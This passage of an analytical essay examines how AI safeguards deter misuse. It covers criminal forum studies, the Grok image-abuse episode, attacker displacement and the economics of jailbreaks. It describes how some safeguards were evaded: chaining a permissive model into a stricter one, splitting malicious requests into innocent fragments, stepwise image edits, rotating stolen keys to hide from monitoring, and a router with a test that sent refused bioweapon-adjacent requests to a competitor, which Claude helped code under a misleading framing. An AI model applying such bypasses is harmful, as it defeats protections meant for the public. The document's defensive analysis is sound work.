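By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing and research, although some of this built on existing work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the company's preparations to sell shares to the public gave it another reason to cooperate. Open hostility with the administration, or the risk that the government would turn off its models again, could have interfered with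 the sale.

Most of the government's leverage came from its legal powers, and a developer that had never mentioned safety could have received the same order. Anthropic had not clearly broken a promise, because it had said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through. But it had also called Fable 5 safe for general use, and officials may have judged it by that simpler claim. The best evidence that they did is the anonymous source's single remark about overconfidence.

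Capability explains the reaction better. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release. This rule is based on what a model can do and applies to every developer, regardless of its safety promises. It is also consistent with the government leaving weaker models alone, even though they could find the same vulnerabilities.

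Still, capability and safety messaging are hard to separate in this case. Anthropic first offered a Mythos model only to selected users, then released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards. That sequence implied that the underlying model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so any gap in those safeguards was bound to look serious. A company releasing the same model without such precautions might have faced less alarm over a narrow jailbreak, but it would also have given attackers far more help.

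The people who found the jailbreak worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, and their findings went to the authorities, so they were adversarial users only in the broad sense, not abusers. Neither Amazon nor the government has suggested that Anthropic's safety claims prompted the test. The case is therefore evidence about the consequences of a jailbreak, not about what attracts people to look for one.

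In June 2026, a narrow jailbreak with no real uplift helped take a leading model offline for nearly three weeks, which could change the incentives of other attackers. Such jailbreaks had previously been little more than curiosities. If officials react the same way again, a rival company or hostile government will have reason to look for one even when its output is useless. That incentive would shrink if governments and developers agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

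## How far safeguards deter unskilled abusers

A rival company or a hostile government can spend months looking for a jailbreak. Casual abusers usually lose interest much sooner, so a safeguard can stop most of them even if experts eventually bypass it.

### Deterrence by friction

Refusals, account bans and expired jailbreaks create *friction*, which makes misuse slower and more tiresome but not impossible. How much this deters people depends on how easily they give up. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request succeeds 20% of the time, and a casual user has a 50% chance of giving up after each refusal. About 33% of these users eventually succeed. If a better safeguard cuts the success rate per attempt to 5%, only about 10% do. If determined users have a 2% chance of giving up after each refusal, the same improvement lowers their eventual success rate only from 93% to 72%.

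How long a jailbreak lasts matters most to people who need one repeatedly. If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find and works for 100 days, its user spends an average of six minutes searching per day of use. If it works for only five days, the average rises to two hours, and anyone who has built an automated tool around it has to repair the tool each time a jailbreak stops working.

A banned user who wants to continue has to pay for a new account and perhaps risk being identified. Accounts are cheap for people who know where to buy them. In June 2025, a seller on a criminal forum offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each. A casual abuser who has never visited such a forum is more likely to stop after a ban.

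### What criminals tell each other about jailbreaks

Criminals' own conversations provide the most detailed evidence of how much safeguards hinder them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

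The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover a range of topics. A language model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding.

Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "dark AI", chatbots without safeguards that they had supposedly retrained for crime. Novices often asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped novices learn hacking or build working tools. People who claimed to run one of the best-known products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a widely known jailbreak.

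Interest in dark AI declined from early 2024, and forum users talked more about jailbreaking mainstream models. Jailbreaking worked at first, but after late 2024 frustration became widespread because new jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many users thought DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had weaker safeguards than its American rivals.

The discussion then moved to jailbreaks for open-weight models running offline. Such a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model from outside. But these models were slower and much less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. People who accepted these drawbacks to avoid the safeguards on better models must have found those safeguards a real obstacle.

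Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have clear benefits even when people can get around them fairly easily, because the added cost stops criminals from keeping a method going long enough to build a large operation on it. They compare this to the "whack-a-mole" policing of other online crime, which looks futile but makes taking part more expensive. They probably weren't looking for a result that flattered AI companies, since their paper is otherwise sharply critical of the industry and they acknowledge that this conclusion may seem odd in it.

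### Other reasons novices got little from AI

Safeguards can't fully explain novices' lack of success, because novices also got little out of dark AI products, which had few safeguards or none. Forum users repeatedly explained that you need to understand code to spot a model's mistakes or even ask it to correct them. When one user posted a method for hiding malware with DeepSeek's help, another dismissed it, saying a security analyst would need only an hour a day to deal with such work.

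Novices also needed AI less than one might expect. They can already buy or download ready-made scripts, so a chatbot that writes a poor imitation doesn't make them more capable. Many come to the forums for company as much as for instruction, and a chatbot doesn't offer a community.

The safeguards may still have mattered indirectly. A novice could use a capable model that refused some requests or an unrestricted model that wasn't very good. Hughes and colleagues' evidence doesn't show what novices would have done with a model that was both capable and unrestricted, because hardly any of them had one.

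Much of the abuse that did succeed relied on requests that safeguards normally allow, so the friction they add did little to deter it. The main uses on these forums were low-level moneymaking schemes, such as filling websites with generated articles to earn advertising revenue, or producing cheap e-books. Romance scammers used models to write messages to more victims at once. A request for a friendly message or an article about gardening looks the same whoever sends it.

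*AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, says that safeguards on the major chatbots are "having significant effects in reducing harm". The forum data can't support a claim that strong. The threads show that jailbreaking became more laborious, but Hughes and colleagues had no count of the crimes that people abandoned as a result.

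### Whether the conclusion held in 2026

AI coding tools improved quickly around the start of 2026, so Hughes and colleagues added a second sample. They read 575 threads from a larger set of 175,290 that ran to 10 July 2026.

The biggest change was that forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry did. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, legal or not. They also began to advertise and request AI skills, and some used AI agents for dull administrative work and for running bots.

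The conclusion about novices still held. Beginners often complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it. Jailbreaking remained a major interest, but the methods had become more elaborate. One user described how to combine models from two companies so that the more permissive model's reply influenced the stricter one. This takes more effort than pasting in a paragraph from a forum, which had once been enough.

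This second sample is weaker than the first, however. The language model's labels supplied 548 of the 575 threads, and the other two methods added only 27. Hughes and colleagues had warned that the threads chosen this way in their first sample would have given a "wholly misleading" picture on their own, because they overrepresented long discussions about coding. The second sample may therefore exaggerate how much of the criminal interest in AI was about coding. It also ends nine days after Fable 5 returned to public use, so it contains almost nothing about the most capable models. If newer models can finish a whole project without expert help, lack of skill will hold novices back less than it did in these threads, and stopping them will depend more on the safeguards.

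Claude became more popular among criminals even though forum users considered it one of the harder models to jailbreak. They adopted it because it was good at tasks it had no reason to refuse. Anthropic's strictness didn't put these users off, though it doesn't seem to have attracted them either.

### A smaller study of more exclusive forums

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so their data may miss the more serious criminals. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) partly fill that gap in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. Working with the security company Flare Systems, they searched for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. About 45% of the threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which they describe as elite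 communities that admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

The two studies broadly agree. Members of these forums also saw DeepSeek as permissive and Claude as more resistant, and dismissed many criminal AI products as scams. Dupont and colleagues found 27 such products, only six of which were mentioned more than twice. Some members recommended running an open-weight model at home, but others replied that it would never match the speed and power of a commercial one.

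Of the 61 threads that mentioned legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek, 12 Claude, 11 Grok and six Gemini. ChatGPT's lead probably reflects its popularity. But Dupont and colleagues note that Google's and Microsoft's products were much rarer in these threads than in surveys of technology workers, while DeepSeek, Grok and Llama were more common. That is consistent with criminals preferring models they believe to be permissive. One member claimed in April 2025 that Grok had no restrictions and would describe a method of fraud on request. These are only opinions, and Dupont and colleagues make no claim about how secure the models were.

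In May 2025, someone on Exploit.in offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Another member replied that Claude was hard to jailbreak, since its own developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one, and took the bounty as a reason not to expect a cheap solution. This is a single remark, but it shows that a public challenge can discourage a criminal, even if it attracts people who enjoy challenges.

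Fear of monitoring was another source of friction. Experienced members agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated actively with the police. One advised the others to imagine they were in an investigator's office each time they opened a chat. Members were just as suspicious of criminal AI services, which might steal their data or be police traps. In terms of the expected-gain formula, these criminals saw a real chance of being caught on either kind of hosted service. The fear wasn't a dominant theme, though, making up 3.2% of the coded remarks, compared with 12.8% for jailbreaking.

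### What forum threads leave out

Forum posts show only what people choose to tell strangers, and criminals have reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that if any method worked well, sellers would by now be offering tools and guides based on it, as they have with earlier techniques. They also acknowledge that some of this trade may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Dupont and colleagues add that some posters are undercover security analysts.

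Casual abusers are missing from forum data because someone who asks a chatbot for something forbidden, gets a refusal and gives up doesn't write a post about it. If friction works best on people like this, studies of forum data will underestimate its effect.

What criminals say about AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggested tracking how many criminal products claim to use AI, but cautioned that advertising doesn't mean adoption. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud communities on the dark-web forum Dread, found that 86% of AI-related content concerned the early stages of fraud, where people build skills and gather resources. Only eight of more than 1,000 mentions concerned the stages where they carry out the fraud and extract the money. Safeguards could explain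 some of this, but so could the fact that moving stolen money takes bank accounts and accomplices, which a chatbot can't supply.

Dupont and colleagues also excluded threads about making pornography or intimate images of people without their consent. They considered these threads peripheral to the spread of innovation among criminals, and noted that they came mainly from low-level hacking forums. This kind of abuse probably now takes the least skill, and the best evidence on it comes from elsewhere.

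### What happened when Grok removed the friction

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. They could reply to someone's picture and ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

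*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how X reduced the effort needed to make and publish a fake intimate image. Previously, someone had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the victim, generate the image in private, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all of this without a jailbreak.

In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

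Estimates of how many images were sexualised differ widely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had been in a legal dispute with Musk, randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* explains that an OpenAI model rated each image, and that people then checked the ones that seemed to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million. AI Forensics had published its own analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January.

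| Estimate | Images examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

The gap between 3 million and 1.8 million probably comes mostly from what each group counted. Chance doesn't explain it, since a random sample of 20,000 should give a total within about 30,000 of the right one. The Center included men and children, and treated any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. In AI Forensics' data, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Pictures of these women make up about 43% of all the images, close to the New York Times figure. None of the three groups could establish how many of the people pictured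 had consented.

The Center's figure for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children and extrapolated to about 23,000 over eleven days. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, though even the low end is large for that period. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000, but that is the middle of the estimate.

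### Why Grok is not a clean comparison

Weak safeguards may not have caused all of this. The editing feature was new, so there is no earlier period with strict safeguards to compare against. X also built the feature into a network that already had the victims' photographs and an audience, which a separate image generator with equally weak safeguards would not have provided.

Musk, the owner, promoted it too. On 31 December, he posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that day. Hughes and colleagues note that the company had openly marketed the model as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. Many users may have concluded that their behavior was acceptable, or at least that nobody would punish them for it. In that case, they had less reason to fear being caught, and the abuse also took less effort.

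The next development is more informative because the tool, the network and the owner stayed the same. On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. A modest fee wouldn't stop a determined abuser, so this fits the idea that many users weren't very determined. However, the drop may have had other causes. Governments had started investigations, victims were protesting in public, and the novelty may have been wearing off. Payment also makes a user easier to identify. The Star reports that people without subscriptions could still edit images, and Grok's own app and website continued to produce sexual images in private, so some of the abuse may have moved there instead of stopping.

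In mid-January, X added a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse about 50,000 in which it produced an image. In 1,526 of these, or about 3%, a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok supplied one.

Comparing this 3% with the Center's 65% would greatly overstate the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, while the Center counted any sexualised picture, whatever the user had asked for. The distribution of cases among users is more informative. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, with 170 repeat offenders accounting for 56% of them and the nine most active users for a fifth. This pattern is to be expected if friction had driven off casual users and left a persistent minority,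 but nobody has published equivalent figures for early January, when the same minority may already have been active.

Users who still got past the new restrictions needed little skill to do so. They often asked for a series of small changes to clothing or pose, each of which might look harmless. Some supplied one picture of a person and another of a costume, so the text of the request revealed little. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to judge the whole conversation, including the images.

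Lax safeguards, rather than a safety commitment, attracted unskilled abusers to Grok, where they could make forbidden images easily and for free. Legal penalties may have less effect on people who seek out specialist services. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make such images, in which Cuevas and Ribeiro found that a new US regulation did not suppress the activity. The European Union's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect only at the start of December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it works.

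### Black-market prices as a measure of safeguards

Long before the Grok episode, people on the forums were selling fake nude images as a service. In a 2023 advertisement, one group charged $1 for a single picture or $40 for 50. Hughes and colleagues find this trade somewhat encouraging, because nobody would pay for an image they could easily get from a free chatbot. They suggest that researchers could track these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work.

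The reasoning is easiest to follow from the seller's costs. If no cheaper alternative exists, the price of an image has to cover at least

price ≥ (cost of finding a jailbreak ÷ images sold before it expires) + cost of producing one image

Suppose a seller spends $500 finding a jailbreak, and each image costs 10 cents to produce. If the jailbreak lasts long enough to sell 1,000 images, the seller must charge at least 60 cents each to break even. If the developer blocks it after 100, the minimum rises to $5.10. The price depends on how hard a safeguard is to beat and how quickly the developer repairs it. If a mainstream product drops its safeguards altogether, as Grok almost did, the price should fall sharply.

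A market price has an advantage over laboratory tests such as the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, which estimated what it would cost a skilled tester to find a jailbreak. The market price shows what ordinary abusers pay in practice, including the seller's profit and compensation for risk. It also reflects the combined effect of all the developer's safeguards, including account bans, which most laboratory tests leave out.

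But a price can change for reasons unrelated to safeguards. It falls when computing gets cheaper or more sellers compete, and it rises when the police make arrests. A low price could mean weak safeguards or little demand. Many offers are also fraudulent. Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked increase in 2026 in people selling access to Claude that they didn't have, and the prices in such offers aren't evidence of how hard real access is to get.

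Open-weight models create a more basic problem with using the market price to judge a developer's safeguards. If an unrestricted model can produce a similar image for 80 cents, few people will pay $5.10 for one from a jailbroken commercial model. The seller who relies on the jailbreak goes out of business, and the price stays near 80 cents however good the commercial developer's safeguards become. The price then reflects the cheapest adequate tool available to criminals, which may have nothing to do with that developer.

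To assess one developer, researchers would have to compare prices for the same model, for instance an ordinary resold account and one that comes with a working jailbreak. The difference would approximate what buyers would pay to get past that developer's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues propose only the general idea and have not collected a series of prices. The weeks around 29 December 2025 would be a good first test, because sellers of fake nude images suddenly had a free competitor with millions of users.

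## Where deterred users go and what draws skilled attackers

A safeguard that deters people from abusing one developer's model may stop the abuse or only move it elsewhere, an effect criminologists call displacement. If casual abusers leave and determined ones stay, the developer faces fewer attackers, but those who remain are harder to stop.

### Visible locks and hidden trackers

A thief who sees a lock on a steering wheel can take the next car instead, so one owner's lock may increase a neighbour's risk. A precaution that thieves can't see lowers the neighbour's risk, because thieves have to be wary of every car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested this idea on LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so they are just as likely to steal a car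 with it as one without. If theft falls after LoJack arrives in a city, every car owner there benefits.

LoJack first appeared in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Car theft had since fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary by NBER, the US research bureau that circulated the study. Other changes in those cities may have contributed, but a general fall in crime is unlikely to explain the drop because the rates of other crimes hardly changed.

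These effects are surprisingly large, because only about 2% of cars have LoJack five years after it enters a market. This is probably because professional thieves steal many cars. A thief who steals one car has a 2% chance of picking one with a transmitter, but a thief who steals 100 has an 87% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.98^100), and that car may lead the police to the others.

There is little sign that deterred thieves moved to the suburbs or took up other kinds of crime. Car theft also fell in the rest of the state, though less than in the central cities, and other crimes didn't rise appreciably.

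People who buy hidden precautions get little of the benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra LoJack, a hidden car tracker, brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost in high-crime areas, but that buyers received less than 10% of those benefits. The wider benefit depends on thieves not knowing which cars have the tracker. If a manufacturer put LoJack in every car of one model and advertised the fact, thieves could avoid that model, just as they can avoid cars with visible locks.

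### Which AI safeguards resemble which precaution

| Safeguard | Closest precaution for a car | When the abuser finds out | Likely effect on other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, or a block that notifies the user | Visible lock | Immediately | More abuse, if the abuser tries another model |
| Monitoring, followed by account bans | Hidden tracker | After the ban | Less abuse, if abusers fear monitoring everywhere |
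| Silently weakened answers | None | Perhaps never | Little, as long as the abuser keeps trying |

A developer can use more than one of these. Besides Fable 5's visible blocks, Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse afterwards.

That later analysis comes closest to LoJack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement team, tips from partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, if possible, who they were, then ban the accounts. This work can also protect other developers' users. After OpenAI warned about a repeat offender on its own platform, Anthropic found someone using Claude to mass-produce political posts that looked like ordinary Kenyans' spontaneous opinions.

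However, abusers know more about where they are monitored than car thieves know about which cars have trackers. The large AI companies announce that they monitor their users, and abusers can be sure that no company is monitoring an open-weight model they run on their own computers. The forum discussions suggest that monitoring at one hosted service may make criminals wary of the others, but it also gives them a reason to prefer open-weight models.

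A developer also can't take back an answer the way police can recover a stolen car with a tracker. One person in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs locally without Claude. Abusers can also evade monitoring. A hacktivist in the same report rotated through stolen access keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners.

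Silently weakening an answer hinders the abuse without prompting the abuser to look elsewhere. Anthropic briefly tried this with Fable 5. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) defended the restrictions, saying that they kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips, for example, and left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. But honest users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and once they learn that such restrictions exist, they may distrust every poor answer.

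### How safeguards change the mix of attackers

Suppose 1,000 casual abusers and 50 skilled ones divide evenly between two developers with equally good models and weak safeguards. One developer then adds strong safeguards. Of its 500 casual abusers, 300 move to the other developer, 150 give up and 50 stay. Its 25 skilled abusers all stay because they can get past the safeguards with some extra work. Later, its model becomes much more capable than the other developer's, and 15 of the other developer's 25 skilled abusers switch to it.

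| Stage (invented figures) | Guarded: casual | Guarded: skilled | Guarded: skilled share | Lax: casual | Lax: skilled | Lax: skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguards | 500 | 25 | 5% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| After the safeguards | 50 | 25 | 33% | 800 | 25 | 3% |
| After the guarded model pulls ahead | 50 | 40 | 44% | 800 | 10 | 1% |

After the guarded developer adds safeguards, its total falls from 525 to 75 and the skilled share rises from 5% to 33%, only because casual abusers leave. A developer that finds a high share of skilled attackers in its logs therefore can't conclude that its safeguards or reputation attracted them. It would have to show that the number of skilled attackers had grown, and in this example that number grows only when the model becomes more capable.

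The safeguards drove away 450 casual abusers. A third of them stopped altogether, and the other 300 moved to the lax developer. The share who give up in reality is uncertain, but the fall in images after X restricted Grok suggests that some casual abusers do.

Drawing skilled attackers from a lax developer to a guarded one could be good or bad for everyone else. Suppose they succeed 90% of the time at the lax developer and 30% of the time at the guarded one. If each success does equal damage at either, those who switch do a third of the damage they would have done at the lax one. But the guarded developer's model may be more capable, which could make each success more damaging. If the damage per success more than triples, the switch does more damage overall.

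Real developers would find this mix hard to measure, because AI can make an unskilled attacker look skilled. Anthropic found in its study of banned accounts that skill was a weak guide to risk, and concluded that the dividing line is now orchestration, or how well an actor organises AI to run an operation. Its September report says that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. The hacktivist with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

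### Why skilled attackers accept the extra effort

The expected-gain formula shows why a skilled attacker might choose the harder target. In another invented example, a lax model gives an attacker a 90% chance of something worth $100,000, for $5,000 of effort. The expected gain is $85,000, leaving out the risk of getting caught. A guarded model gives only a 30% chance and takes $20,000 of effort, but it can do things the lax model can't, so success is worth $400,000. Its expected gain is $100,000, which makes it the better target. If either model can do the task, success is worth $100,000 on both, and the guarded model's expected gain drops to $10,000.

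Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5 is especially attractive to malicious actors relies on the same logic. The company wrote in June 2026 that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The remark about malicious actors is a reasonable prediction of what attackers want rather than a count of attacks.

The clearest evidence that capability attracts attackers comes from *illicit distillation*, the unauthorised copying of a model by training another one on its outputs. Attackers have little reason to copy a weak model. Anthropic has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February 2026. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. OpenAI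 has complained about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of it in 2026. These attackers evidently target leading models regardless of their developers' reputations for safety.

A guarded model's advantage doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker who waits about half a year can therefore expect similar hacking ability from a model whose safeguards nobody can enforce. By Epoch AI's estimate, a jailbreak that takes two months to find gives an attacker a four-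 or five-month advantage. That could be valuable to a spy with an urgent target, but it matters less to a fraudster, who can usually wait.

Open-weight models are also already good enough for some serious attacks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese lab Zhipu, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially harmful biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Attackers who need only this level of help have little reason to try to get past a guarded model's safeguards.

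### What attackers did after a refusal

Developers' threat reports sometimes show where users took a request after it was blocked. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. The abusers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

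This fits the idea that strong safeguards send attackers to other models, but there are simpler explanations. The public could use Fable 5 for only about a quarter of the period and couldn't use Mythos 5 at all. The report also covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected.

The exception, which appears to be a campaign by Zhipu, gives unusually direct evidence of why an attacker moved. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic observed Zhipu employees switching to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could produce the Firefox attacks. Nobody has shown how much the copied answers contributed to that ability, but if they helped, some of the effort diverted from Fable improved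 a model that anyone can download.

In another case, a request went to a competitor automatically. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer knew that these customers were sensitive to blocked requests, and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model anything Claude would refuse.

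Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then added a test that failed if a prohibited biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Meanwhile, Claude kept helping with editing for the chikungunya research.

The dangerous requests moved to the competitor while the users stayed, so a count of users would have missed the displacement. Switching took the scientists no effort once the software was in place, which greatly weakens friction as a deterrent. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, takes the case as a reminder that one lab's safety rules "only go so far". The refusals' effect depends on how good the competitor's answers were, which Anthropic doesn't report. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

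Deterred users sometimes turn to an older model from the same developer. A researcher working on highly pathogenic bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. The safeguards reduced the uplift, though the misuse continued.

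Other abusers stayed with the same model and changed what they asked for. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims attributed to anonymous sources. Both cases are displacement too, though the propagandist's substitute was probably less dangerous to the people concerned.

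OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had eventually gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether this campaign was planned with one of those models or by people alone.

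In both the chikungunya and Japanese cases, the abusers kept using the guarded model for work it would accept. A refusal may therefore drive away only an abuser's dangerous requests. That helps the developer, who can learn from the remaining requests what the abuser is doing elsewhere, as OpenAI did from the status reports.

Using several models isn't by itself a sign of displacement. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian operator who had ChatGPT write prompts, apparently for a video-making model, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios mentions no refusal in either case. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps in which Claude wrote the conversations of fake users, another company's model suggested short replies, and an image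 model made the profile pictures. These abusers seem to have combined models because different models are good at different things, as a legitimate business would.

### Whether a danger warning is also an advertisement

A developer that says it is restricting a model because it is too dangerous also tells criminals that the model is good at something they want. This warning could make access seem more valuable to them, but the restriction also lowers their chance of success. Published test scores give much of the same information, so the warning should matter most to people who don't follow those scores.

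One case in Anthropic's September report comes close to confirming the idea. A Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system to obtain its access keys. The criminal then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all failed.

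This case shows that an unreleased model can attract an attacker, but not that a warning attracted this one. Anthropic doesn't identify the model or explain how the criminal knew about it. Early access to any powerful model would be useful to a criminal, and probably easy to sell, whether or not its developer had called it dangerous. Better evidence would be a rise in such attempts after a public warning about one model, with no similar rise after an equally capable model was announced without a warning.

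Some evidence also points against a strong advertising effect. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although Chinese labs were running thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its public models. The labs presumably knew about the Mythos models, but fake accounts can't reach models that are closed to the public. Restricted access seems to have outweighed any interest the warnings created.

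The restriction may instead direct attackers towards the organisations that have access. Anthropic reports that some groups look for a way into restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The criminal who wanted the pre-release model took this route and never compromised Anthropic's own systems. A developer that shares a dangerous model with selected partners therefore depends on their security as well as its own.

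## How developers decide what to reveal, block and promise

Besides choosing who can use a restricted model, a developer influences attackers by deciding how much of its rules to publish, whether to show users when a safeguard has acted, how many harmless requests to block and how much safety to promise. Customers, researchers and governments also react to these decisions, and developers sometimes explain them without mentioning attackers.

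### Publishing or withholding the rules

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Under *Kerckhoffs's principle*, only the key has to stay secret. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker who knows the method still can't try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds, but replacing a leaked method could take years. Publishing the design is optional under the principle, but it lets outside experts look for mistakes.

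The principle fits AI safeguards badly because they have nothing quite like a key. The closest equivalent is the exact boundary between the requests a classifier allows and those it blocks. An attacker can learn about that boundary by sending requests, and the developer usually has to retrain the classifier to move it. Hiding the design therefore protects an AI developer more than it would protect the maker of a good cipher, although a patient attacker may still work out enough of it.

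Anthropic's list of the cybersecurity uses that Fable 5 should block is among the more detailed public rules. Anthropic explained that it prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders. It also prohibits some tasks that defenders perform regularly, such as evading detection, because they are so common in real attacks. Its stated aim was to start a discussion about what should be blocked. It didn't discuss whether the list might help attackers. Readers can only infer that it considered this risk from the details it left out, such as the scores at which a classifier blocks a request.

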